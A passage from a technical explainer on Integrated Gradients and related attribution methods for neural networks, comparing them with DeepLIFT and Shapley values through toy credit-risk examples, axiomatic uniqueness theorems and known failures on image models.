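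A small gap doesn't guarantee accurate attributions. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the numerical error in the total, but errors in the individual attributions can cancel. For example, the risk score min(x1, 1) + ReLU(x2 − 1) counts only the first inquiry (x1) and only the missed payments (x2) after the first. An applicant with two of each has a risk score of 2, and the exact attributions are 1 and 1. With three steps, the attributions are 0.67 and 1.33, which are each off by a third but still add up to 2.

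*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) shows that errors of this size occur in practice. It gives an algorithm that computes Integrated Gradients exactly for ReLU networks, where the gradient changes only when the path crosses a kink. The algorithm cuts the path at every kink, takes one gradient from each piece, and weights it by the piece's length. The toy path has kinks at α = 1/3 and α = 0.4, so three gradients are enough. On three networks that classify small images, the usual approximation was off by 25% to 45% on average, even with enough steps to pass the completeness check. The trapezoidal rule, which adds the gradient at the baseline and gives the two endpoints half weight, was more accurate with fewer steps. On the toy path, it changes the four-step total from 3.75 to 3.125.

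The exact method works for the logit but not for the probability, because the sigmoid is curved. For large image networks, it can also take about 14,000 gradients per image, according to *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (Swain and Singhi, 2024). A network for tabular data usually has far fewer units and therefore fewer kinks. Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate their algorithm with an invented loan network that takes age and income. In that network, the line from a 20-year-old earning $30,000 to a 30-year-old earning $50,000 has only three pieces.

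When the exact method does not apply, one can double the number of points until the individual scores stop changing. *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling* (2026) does this for networks used in biology, with a tolerance of about 0.1%. It places the points by Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a classical rule for integrating smooth functions, and gets completeness gaps below 0.00001 with 32 or 64 points.

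Other researchers have tried to save steps by spacing them unevenly. In *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023) use the fact that an image's class probability flattens out early on the line, as in the Google group's brightness experiment. They divide the line into intervals and give each a number of steps proportional to the square root of the change in probability across it. On InceptionV3, an image network, their method was 2.6 to 3.6 times faster for the same completeness gap.

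Swain and Singhi instead use 200 images to estimate where the gradients change fastest, then use the same step positions for all images. The average gap on InceptionV3, as a share of the output change, was:

| Steps | Evenly spaced | Optimized positions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 71% | 40% |
| 32 | 37% | 22% |
| 64 | 17% | 12% |
| 128 | 6.6% | 6.5% |

The advantage is large with few steps and almost gone at 128. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) likewise reports that its own adaptive spacing makes little difference to plain Integrated Gradients. Spacing rules designed for images may also work poorly on small ReLU networks. If the toy path were cut into quarters, Bhat and Raychowdhury's rule, applied to the risk score, would put about three quarters of the steps in the second half, where the gradient is constant, and only a quarter in the interval containing the kink at 0.4. Gradients of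 a small credit network are quick to compute, so it is simpler to use several hundred evenly spaced steps or the exact method.

### The 2017 applications and the case for axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to five kinds of networks. The first was GoogleNet, an object recognition network, with a black image as the baseline. They found that the resulting pictures reflected each photograph's distinctive features better than gradient × input did. The second network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from images of the retina. The scores were concentrated on a few spots that appeared to be lesions, and were positive around the edges and negative inside.

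Two networks processed text. One predicted the type of answer a question calls for, and its baseline replaced each word's numerical representation with a vector of zeros. The scores matched known rules, such as "how many" indicating a number, and suggested new ones, such as "total number". They also showed that the network had accidentally learned to treat the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. The other network translated text, and the German word "morgen" received most of its score from "morning".

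The fifth application was to networks that predict whether a molecule is active against a biological target. In one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs −3%. In a related network, several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. The group inspected the architecture and found that it did not fully combine atom features with atom-pair features, so all atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically. This is the most convincing of the five cases because the scores led the group to a design fault that it could confirm without relying on them.

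These were demonstrations, and the paper reports no error rate for any of them. The group had considered two kinds of tests. One alters the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far the prediction falls, but it may fall only because the network was not trained on such unnatural images. The other checks whether the scores lie inside a box drawn around the object, but a network may legitimately use the surroundings, such as the leaf under a butterfly. The group concluded that no test they could think of separated errors caused by the attribution method from those caused by the model or the altered data, so they started from axioms, properties that any good method should have.

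Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, reply that a set of axioms may be incomplete, so measurement is still necessary. Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020), in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, ran such a test on 50,000 photographs, replacing the highest-scoring patches with their average colour. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient × input and worse than several other methods, including guided backpropagation. But guided backpropagation produces almost the same map whichever class it is supposed to explain, according to Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* A test that ranks it above Integrated Gradients must be measuring something besides how well a method explains a particular prediction, so I think the 2017 group's distrust of such tests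 was partly justified, though that doesn't mean that satisfying the axioms makes the scores accurate.

### Variants that change the path

The straight line is one of many possible routes. For any smooth path γ(α) from baseline to input, one can multiply each feature's gradient by the speed at which that feature is changing, and integrate:

ai = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂xi · γi′(α) dα

Attribution methods of this form are called path methods, and the same proof shows that they are all complete. In the toy network, changing the inquiries first and the missed payments second raises the output from 0 to 1 and then to 3, which gives scores of 1 and 2. Reversing the order swaps the two scores. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line with a uniqueness theorem based on symmetry between features.

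Kavak and Wachinger point out that when the endpoints are fixed, changing the path can only shift credit between features. The path matters only to the extent that features interact. If the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every path gives the same scores.

Guided Integrated Gradients chooses its path to avoid noise that the straight line can pick up in image networks. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) move only some features at each step, typically a tenth of the pixels. They choose those with the smallest absolute gradients among the features that have not yet reached their final values. The group measured how well the scores matched regions that people had marked, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one network and a large set of photographs, this measure rose from 0.655 with the straight line to 0.712.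 On 165 retinal images it fell from 0.833 to 0.619, but reached 0.863 when the group forced the path to return to the straight line at 20 points. The method is complete in theory, but Swain and Singhi still found a gap of 61% with 128 steps.

In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) treat the difference between baseline and input as a matrix. They split it into components by singular value decomposition and add the largest first, so that an image's broad structure appears before its fine detail. They report cleaner attribution maps and better test results than earlier path methods on several image data sets. For a single row of a table, however, the matrix has only one component, so the method follows the same straight path as Integrated Gradients and gives the same scores.

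*IDGI* (2023) keeps the same path but divides each step's change in output among the features differently. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes Integrated Gradients as dividing it roughly in proportion to the gradients, and IDGI as dividing it in proportion to their squares. The squared gradients don't measure how far each feature moved, so a lender using IDGI could see income credited with raising an applicant's risk score even when that applicant's income equals the baseline.

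### Variants that change the baseline

Expected Gradients replaces the single baseline with many, drawn at random from the training data. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, define the score as an average over both the baseline x′ and the position α:

EGi(x) = average of (xi − x′i) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi

Each random draw needs only one gradient. The scores add up to the output minus the average output over the training data. Two baselines with the same output can divide the same total differently between the features. Suppose the toy network has a second baseline, with one inquiry and one missed payment. Its output is also 0, but both gradients are always 1 on the line from there to the applicant, so the scores are 2 and 1. Averaging these with the scores for the clean record gives 1.9 and 1.1.

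Erion and colleagues compared Expected Gradients with Integrated Gradients on simulated tabular data with correlated features, using 18 measures of how well a method identifies the most important features. Expected Gradients did better on 17, mostly by a few percent or less. Their reported p-value of 0.00007 overstates the evidence because the calculation treats 18 closely related measures as independent trials.

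On images, Kavak and Wachinger found much larger gains from averaging over baselines of random noise. They compared 15 methods on three image collections and two network designs, using nine measures. For one measure, they inserted the highest-scoring pixels first and averaged the class probability as the image filled in. Integrated Gradients scored 0.28 with a black baseline, 0.35 with a single noise baseline, and 0.46 with 16 noise baselines. When they removed the highest-scoring pixels first, where lower is better, the scores were 0.26, 0.13 and 0.09. Using 16 baselines takes 16 times as much computation, but a single noise baseline takes no more computation than a black one.

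Image-generating networks can also produce curved paths. In tests with two of these networks, replacing the curve with a straight line between the same endpoints improved the scores or made no detectable difference in 35 of 48 comparisons for one network and 45 of 48 for the other. With equal computation, averaging over 16 baselines scored better than averaging over 16 paths in 40 of 48 comparisons, so the baseline mattered more than the path in these experiments. The gains may not carry over to tables, because columns usually don't share one scale as pixels do, random noise has no obvious meaning for a column such as account type, and borrowers need baselines of their own.

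Two other proposals change the baseline. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) draws its baselines from the line between a starting baseline and the input. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) starts with little information about the features, gradually reveals their values, and attributes the change in the network's expected output to the features.

### Variants that change what is explained

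In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) extend the same integral to units in a hidden layer and to the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They use it to train networks whose explanations change less when the input changes slightly.

Integrated Hessians explains pairs of features. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, start from the fact that a feature's Integrated Gradients score is itself a function of all the inputs. They apply Integrated Gradients to that score, which shows how much feature j contributed to the score of feature i. For two different features, the result is

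Γij(x) = (xi − x′i)(xj − x′j) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²F(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xi∂xj dα dβ

Suppose a risk score is x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2, where each feature is 1 if a warning sign is present and 0 if it is not. The score is 1 if exactly one sign is present and 0 if neither or both are. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both features 0 when both signs are present, the same as when neither is. Integrated Hessians gives each feature a main effect of 0.5 and an interaction of −0.5 with the other. These four numbers also add up to 0, the change in the output, but they show that each feature has a main effect, which its interaction with the other feature cancels.

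The group tested this on simulated data with 10 features and 20 pairwise interactions, removing the interactions that each method ranked highest and retraining the network. In the main example, Integrated Hessians found the strongest interactions faster than every alternative except an approximate Shapley index, which needs far more computation.

The linear pieces of a ReLU network have second derivatives of 0, so the formula would detect no interactions, even in the toy network. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation, without retraining. This means the interaction scores are computed on a slightly different network from the one that scored the applicant.

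## What the axioms prove, and how both methods relate to Shapley values

DeepLIFT attributes 1.5 of the toy applicant's risk score of 3 to the inquiries, while Integrated Gradients attributes 1.8. Both answers satisfy completeness, and there is no true split to check them against. The Google group tried to settle such disagreements with axioms, and argued that these axioms single out Integrated Gradients. Other researchers have since found gaps in this argument and repaired it with additional axioms.

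### The axioms

Besides completeness, Sundararajan and colleagues use five axioms:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature's score is not zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with equal outputs for all inputs receive equal scores.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output has a score of zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two networks, its scores are the same weighted sum of the two networks' scores.
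- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal baseline values and equal input values, they receive equal scores.

The plain gradient fails the sensitivity axiom when the output has levelled off, and DeepLIFT fails implementation invariance. Linearity allows a lender that averages the logits of several networks to average their explanations too.

The 2017 paper treats sensitivity as a consequence of completeness because, if only one feature changed, the whole difference in output must go to that feature. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that this also requires unchanged features to score zero. Completeness does not guarantee this, but Integrated Gradients meets the condition because it multiplies each feature's average gradient by the feature's change.

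### The 2017 uniqueness argument

Path methods integrate gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. They satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues claim that no other methods satisfy all four, citing a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about cost sharing. In a cost-sharing problem, several customers use a service, a function gives the total cost of meeting their demands, and a method divides that cost among them. In attribution, features replace the customers and the network's output replaces the cost.

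Selecting one path then requires symmetry. Lerma and Lucas (2021) illustrate this in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* with the product x1·x2, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). In the unit square, the first feature's score is the area under the path and the second feature's score is the area above it. Symmetry requires both to be 1/2. On the curve x2 = x1², the scores are 1/3 and 2/3. The second feature gets more credit because it lags behind the first, so it changes mostly when the first is already large.

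A path that runs partly above the diagonal and partly below it could still pass this test if the areas balance. The proof therefore constructs a symmetric function that changes only while the path is on one side of the diagonal. Only the path on which both features always move together passes every such test, and here that path is the straight line.

The 2017 paper acknowledged that averages over several paths also satisfy all the axioms. One such average is the Shapley value, an older method from game theory. So even as originally stated, the result singled out Integrated Gradients only among methods that use a single path.

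### Two gaps in the argument

Symmetry constrains the path only when two features have the same baseline value and the same input value. Lerma and Lucas show this with a rule that uses a straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. For the toy applicant, who has three inquiries and two missed payments, their formula gives the path (2t + t², t + t²), with t running from 0 to 1. The risk score starts to rise at t = 0.5, when the path has reached 1.25 inquiries and 0.75 missed payments. Both gradients are 1 from there on, so inquiries get a score of 1.75 and missed payments get 1.25, compared with 1.8 and 1.2 for Integrated Gradients.

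Lerma and Lucas call their rule artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight-line path, but the rule does disprove the theorem. In tabular data such as loan applications, two columns will rarely have equal values in both the baseline and the applicant's record, so the symmetry axiom does not constrain the path for most applicants.

Guided Integrated Gradients, which moves the features with the smallest gradients first, is nearly a practical counterexample. Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that it preserves symmetry because symmetric features with equal values stay equal along its path. But its path depends on the network, so it does not satisfy linearity.

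The other gap is that Friedman's theorem, as Lundstrom and colleagues note, covers only costs that never fall when demand rises, and only methods that never give a customer a negative share. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, so attribution methods must allow negative scores, and this admits paths that double back. In the toy network, a path could circle twice around the rectangle between the clean record and the applicant, each time raising inquiries, raising missed payments, lowering inquiries and then lowering missed payments. It would then raise inquiries and, last, missed payments. Inquiries would score −1 and missed payments 4. These scores add up to 3, and the method satisfies linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, but inquiries get a negative score even though more inquiries never lower the risk score.

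### The repaired theorems

Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such paths with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output. They prove that a method satisfies this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy if and only if it is an average over monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction.

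Friedman's theorem applies only to functions that never decrease, so the proof first adds a linear function to the original one. There is a limit to how steeply a smooth function can decrease on a bounded region, so a steep enough linear function ensures that the sum never decreases. The proof then applies Friedman's theorem to the sum and, by linearity, subtracts the linear function's scores. The result extends to ReLU networks as long as the paths do not run along kinks.

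Averages over monotone paths still include Shapley values, so singling out Integrated Gradients takes more axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove that it is the only method satisfying any one of these sets:

| Axioms | Methods considered |
|---|---|
| Symmetry, affine scale invariance | Methods with a single monotone path |
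| Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | All methods with a baseline |
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity, symmetric monotonicity | All methods with a baseline |
| A rule for products of powers, continuity | All methods with a baseline, for analytic functions only |

Analytic functions are very smooth ones that a power series can represent, so the last set does not cover ReLU networks directly.

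Affine scale invariance means that scores do not depend on a feature's units or zero point. Converting a column from Fahrenheit to Celsius, or standardizing it, must leave the scores unchanged if the network and baseline are adjusted to match. This axiom closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. If the features are rescaled so that the baseline is all zeros and the input all ones, symmetry requires every feature to move together. Converting back to the original units gives the straight line. The Lerma–Lucas curve fails the axiom because if the lender recorded missed payments in a unit that turned 2 into 3, the path would become straight and the scores would change from 1.75 and 1.25 to 1.8 and 1.2.

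Proportionality requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. This seems right for dollars owed on two similar loans, but it is harder to justify for features of different kinds. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves say that the axiom seems at first more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models.

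Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one feature's gradient is nowhere larger than another's between baseline and input, its score per unit of change is not larger either. The rule for products of powers divides credit in proportion to the exponents. For x1¹⁰⁰·x2, with a baseline of zeros, it attributes 100/101 of the output to x1 and 1/101 to x2, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature half.

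These theorems are sound, but they show only that someone who accepts their axioms must use Integrated Gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists, since no method in cost sharing has every desirable property. The axioms also don't concern the question a user wants answered. In the earlier credit limit example, Integrated Gradients assigns everything to collateral, whether the applicant asks what raised the limit from zero or what would raise it now.

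The theorems also take the baseline as given and do not require the points along the path to resemble real applicants. The axioms rule out only those artifacts of the attribution method that violate at least one of them, so Sundararajan and colleagues' statement that their approach rules out such artifacts is too broad.

### Two networks that compute the same function

The 2017 paper shows that DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance by comparing two small networks:

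f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The networks differ only in whether they subtract 1 after or before applying the ReLU to x1. The order makes no difference when x1 is at least 1, and both networks output 0 when x1 is less than 1, so their outputs are equal for all inputs. Both output 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

In f, the sum inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 and the output rises from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses a multiplier of 1/2. The scores are 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and −1 × 1/2 = −0.5. g subtracts the threshold inside the inner ReLU, whose output rises from 0 to 2. The sum inside the outer ReLU and the final output both rise from 0 to 1, so the outer multiplier is 1 and the scores are 2 and −1.

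Integrated Gradients follows the path (3α, α), and the output starts to rise at α = 1/2. The gradients are 1 and −1 from there on, so the scores are 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

| Method | Scores for f | Scores for g |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT with Rescale | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| DeepLIFT with RevealCancel | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |

RevealCancel passes this test, but it is not invariant in general. Suppose a network finds the smallest of three numbers by using one ReLU to compare two of them and a second to compare the smaller with the third. If all three are 1 and the baseline is zero, RevealCancel gives 1/4 to each of the first two and 1/2 to the third. The scores therefore depend on which pair the network compares first.

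Where several features meet at one unit, DeepLIFT divides that unit's change among its immediate inputs. The network's wiring determines what those inputs are, so it can affect the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the problem to the chain rule, which they say does not hold for finite differences. That is not quite the reason, because in a chain of single units the ratios Δy/Δh and Δh/Δx do multiply to Δy/Δx.

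Training could arrive at either set of weights, so a lender that retrained its network could find that the explanations had changed even though every risk score had stayed the same.

The main reply is that DeepLIFT is fast. In *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) accept that the Rescale rule is an approximation, but note that it takes about as long as one backward pass and preserves completeness. For a small credit network and a single baseline, the time saved over Integrated Gradients hardly justifies losing implementation invariance. The saving matters more for a lender that compares each of a million accounts with a thousand baselines.

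### When DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients agree

The two methods give the same scores for a single unit that applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum. As the inputs move along a straight line, the sum changes at a constant rate, so the average gradient of the nonlinear function equals the ratio that the Rescale rule uses. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) concludes that Rescale is equivalent to applying Integrated Gradients one layer at a time, and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves the same equivalence.

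DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients can differ in a network with several layers, because a straight line in the input space usually bends in later layers. In the toy network, it bends at the point where inquiries start to have an effect.

The gradient is constant along the path from baseline to input in linear networks, and in ReLU networks without biases when the baseline is all zeros. In both cases, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT reduce to gradient × input. More generally, Ancona and colleagues found in tests on images and text that DeepLIFT was most often a good approximation of Integrated Gradients, especially for simple models.

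The approximation failed in networks that multiply units together, such as recurrent networks with gates. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2). At (3, 2) with a baseline of zeros, the output is 4. Software that overrides the gradient only at the ReLUs scores each feature as if the other factor were fixed at its final value, so each feature gets 4, for a total of 8. Integrated Gradients gives 8/3 and 4/3, which add up to 4.

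### Baseline Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper on dividing the gains or costs of a group among its members. To apply it to one prediction, start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time. Record how much the output changes at each switch, then average each feature's changes over all possible orders. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this version the baseline Shapley value. With n features, the score of feature i is

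φi = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of features other than i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

For the toy applicant, switching inquiries first raises the score from 0 to 1, and then switching missed payments raises it to 3. In the other order, missed payments raise it to 1 and inquiries raise it to 3. Each feature contributes 1 in one order and 2 in the other, so each has a baseline Shapley value of 1.5, the average. These values match the DeepLIFT scores only by coincidence. For an applicant with four of each, the baseline Shapley values are 2.5 and 3.5, while DeepLIFT gives 2.57 and 3.43.

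| Function and input, baseline of zeros | Baseline Shapley | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Toy network at (3, 2) | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.8, 1.2 |
| Toy network at (4, 4) | 2.5, 3.5 | 3, 3 |
| x1 · x2² at (1, 1) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
| (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1) | 170, 46 | 180, 36 |

Sundararajan and Najmi give a different result for the minimum. At (5, 1) they report Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but their own definition gives 1/2 and 1/2.

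Integrated Gradients is the limit of a Shapley value calculation. Suppose we cut each feature's change into many small steps, treat every step as a separate feature, and compute Shapley values. When the steps are taken in random order, those of different features mix, so the path stays close to the straight line. As the steps get smaller, the result approaches Integrated Gradients. The two methods therefore differ in whether each feature changes all at once, as in ordinary Shapley values, or gradually along with the others, as in Integrated Gradients.

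Integrated Gradients attributions can therefore depend on how a feature is stored. For the product x1·x2², the method gives 1/3 to x1 and 2/3 to x2. If the table stored w = x2² instead of x2, the function would be x1·w, and each feature would get 1/2. Shapley values would stay the same, because they use only the baseline and actual values of each feature. Similarly, a lender's choice to explain income or the logarithm of income can change the Integrated Gradients attributions but not the Shapley values.

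Sundararajan and Najmi associate Integrated Gradients with proportionality, an axiom that baseline Shapley values lack. The last row of the table illustrates it, with scores of 180 and 36 in the same ratio as 5 and 1. They associate baseline Shapley values with demand monotonicity, which Integrated Gradients lacks. This axiom requires that if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its score. Lundstrom and colleagues found that Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness proof for Integrated Gradients had the same kind of gap as the 2017 proof, and that non-decreasing positivity repairs it.

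Integrated Gradients can violate demand monotonicity when applied to credit limits. Suppose a credit limit is the smaller of the amounts supported by income and collateral. If collateral supports 1 and the amount supported by income rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the limit rises from 0.9 to 1. Income's Integrated Gradients score falls from 0.9 to 0, while its Shapley value rises from 0.45 to 0.5. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that if a network's gradient changes at a limited rate, its Integrated Gradients scores do too, but ReLU networks do not meet this condition.

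Shapley values also have drawbacks. With 20 features, the exact formula requires the model's output for about a million feature combinations. Sundararajan and colleagues also suspected that mixing input and baseline values could produce combinations unlike anything in the training data. They called the preference for either method's answer for the minimum "somewhat subjective".

Some software computes a common variant of Shapley values that differs from baseline Shapley values because it fills in missing features based on the known ones. In a test by Sundararajan and Najmi on 442 diabetes patients, a linear model used only three of ten features, but this variant gave nonzero scores to the other seven. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a similar case, in which a feature that the model does not use scores as high as a correlated feature that it does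 use. A lender could wrongly conclude from such scores that its network relied on a prohibited characteristic. Baseline Shapley values and Integrated Gradients avoid this error because they satisfy the dummy axiom.

### The Wells Fargo comparison

In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), from model risk management at the bank Wells Fargo, studied how much the choice between the two methods matters for tabular data. They first looked for functions on which the methods agree. These include additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature, and products of different features, such as x1·x2·x3. By linearity, the methods also agree on sums of such terms.

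The result for products is less obvious. At position α on the straight line, each feature equals (1 − α) times its baseline value plus α times its actual value. Multiplying out the gradient gives one term for each way of setting the other features to their baseline or actual values. Averaging each term's weight over the path gives exactly the fractions in the Shapley formula.

The methods differ when a feature enters an interaction nonlinearly. For x1·x2², the group's formulas for the score of x1 are

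Shapley: ½ · (x1 − x1′) · (x2² + x2′²)

Integrated Gradients: ⅓ · (x1 − x1′) · (x2² + x2·x2′ + x2′²)

The two attributions differ by (x1 − x1′)(x2 − x2′)²/6, which shrinks quickly as the baseline gets closer to the applicant. The methods also differ for the maximum of two features, which ReLU networks compute easily. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to the larger feature, while the Shapley value can divide it between the two.

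To test trained networks, the group simulated 10,000 rows of data, with independent features spread evenly between −1 and 2, and fitted ReLU networks. They compared the methods on 100 random points, using the midpoint of 0.5 for every feature as the baseline. In one simulation the true function was additive, so the methods should have agreed, but they differed a little because the fitted networks were not exactly additive. The other simulation used eight features and included a product, a term 0.5·x3·x4², a maximum and an absolute value. In that simulation, the methods did not differ much more on the fitted network than on the true function.

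Feng and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two methods is a matter of convenience, and prefer baseline Shapley values because they also work for decision trees, which have no useful gradients. But their central baseline kept the differences between the methods small. No feature value was more than 1.5 from the baseline, so the two methods' scores for x3 in the term 0.5·x3·x4² could differ by at most 0.28. With a baseline of −1, at the edge of the data, they could differ by 2.25. A clean credit record is also at the edge of the data, since nobody has fewer than zero missed payments. They also did not report how often the methods ranked features differently, and a lender would need to know this before using the methods to list the main reasons for a decision.

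### DeepSHAP and averages over baselines

DeepSHAP uses DeepLIFT to approximate Shapley values for a set of baselines. Its first version, from 2017, used the average of the data as a single baseline. Chen and colleagues showed in 2019 that this is wrong for nonlinear networks. The correct method is to compute the scores separately for each baseline and then average them.

Suppose the toy network has two baselines, a clean record (0, 0) and a record (4, 0) with four inquiries. The network outputs 0 for the first and 2 for the second, so the average output is 1. The average of the two records is (2, 0), and the network outputs 0 for it.

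| Baseline for the applicant (3, 2) | Inquiries | Missed payments | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| (4, 0) | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Average of the two sets of scores | 0.25 | 1.75 | 2 |
| The average record (2, 0) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The averaged scores add up to 2, which is the applicant's output minus the average output of the baselines. Scores that use the average record as the baseline add up to the applicant's output minus the output for that record, and the score for inquiries is four times as large.

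Chen and colleagues prove that averaging baseline Shapley values over a set of baselines gives the exact Shapley value for that set, if a missing feature is modeled by drawing its value from the set. This holds because the Shapley formula only adds and subtracts model outputs. But DeepSHAP replaces each baseline Shapley value with a DeepLIFT score, so averaging over more baselines doesn't remove DeepLIFT's own errors, although errors in opposite directions can cancel.

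The Rescale rule computes the exact Shapley value for each single-input nonlinear function, then divides it proportionally among the terms of the weighted sum. RevealCancel computes exact Shapley values for the positive and negative parts of the sum, then divides those values among the terms. Chen and colleagues tested both rules and a modified RevealCancel on the function ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + 100), using 100 random inputs between −1,000 and 1,000. The modified version came much closer to the exact Shapley values than Rescale did, and modestly closer than the original RevealCancel. The function has only one ReLU, so the test does not show how errors build up over many layers.

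DeepSHAP also violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the product of three features, all equal to 1, and a baseline of zeros. Applying Shapley values layer by layer gives the features 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the product is computed as (x1·x2)·x3, but 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it is computed as x1·(x2·x3). Applying them to the whole function gives each feature 1/3. The layered scores also violate symmetry, because the three features are interchangeable in the product but receive different scores.

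Working layer by layer has an advantage in finance, where one company's score is often an input to another company's model. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, extend DeepSHAP to such chains, including those that combine neural networks with decision trees. Suppose a credit bureau computes the inner unit of the toy network, ReLU(x1 − 1), and sells the result to a bank, which combines it with missed payments to compute the risk score. For the toy applicant, the bureau's score rises by 2 from the baseline and contributes 1.5 to the bank's output. The bank sends the bureau the ratio, 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, and the bureau multiplies its own attributions by it. Inquiries get 2 × 0.75 = 1.5, and neither company has to reveal its model. But if the companies divided the same calculation differently, the applicant's attributions could change.

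## Known failures in image models

Attribution methods can satisfy the axioms and still give misleading explanations. Researchers found most of the known failures on large image classifiers, where oddities are easy to see once the scores are laid over a photograph. Some of these failures come from photographs or very deep networks, but others follow from the methods' formulas and can appear with any input, including a loan application.

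### Black pixels and the baseline

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both scale each pixel's score by its difference from the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, this difference is zero for black pixels, so they score zero however much the network relies on them. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows an attribution map for a killer whale in which the animal's black parts receive no attribution. A baseline of any other single colour has the same effect on pixels of that colour.

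The paper also gives a non-image example from medicine. Suppose a network has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and the baseline is zero for every feature. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, but it gets an attribution score of zero.

Chen and colleagues measured how the choice of baseline affects the credit given to dark pixels, using a network that classified small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection with 76% accuracy. They computed DeepLIFT scores against one black baseline, then averaged the scores over 1,000 baselines drawn at random from the training images, and sorted the pixels by brightness. Dark pixels were common, but they got little of the credit with the black baseline and a large share with the 1,000 images. They also found the same bias in Integrated Gradients. Nobody knows how much credit the dark pixels deserved, so the test shows only that the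 choice of baseline changes how credit is divided among pixels.

Integrated Gradients assigns zero attribution to any pixel that already has its baseline value. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced the method, acknowledged this property, and Sturmfels and colleagues point out that it follows from the definition of a baseline. Such a pixel cannot have moved the output away from the baseline output, so its zero is correct in that sense. The zero still misleads anyone who reads the attribution map as showing which parts of the photograph the network used.

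The article goes through several other baselines, each with a drawback:

| Baseline | Drawback |
|---|---|
| The possible image that differs most from the input | It still contains a lot of information about the input |
| A blurred copy of the input | Pixels that resemble their neighbours get too little credit |
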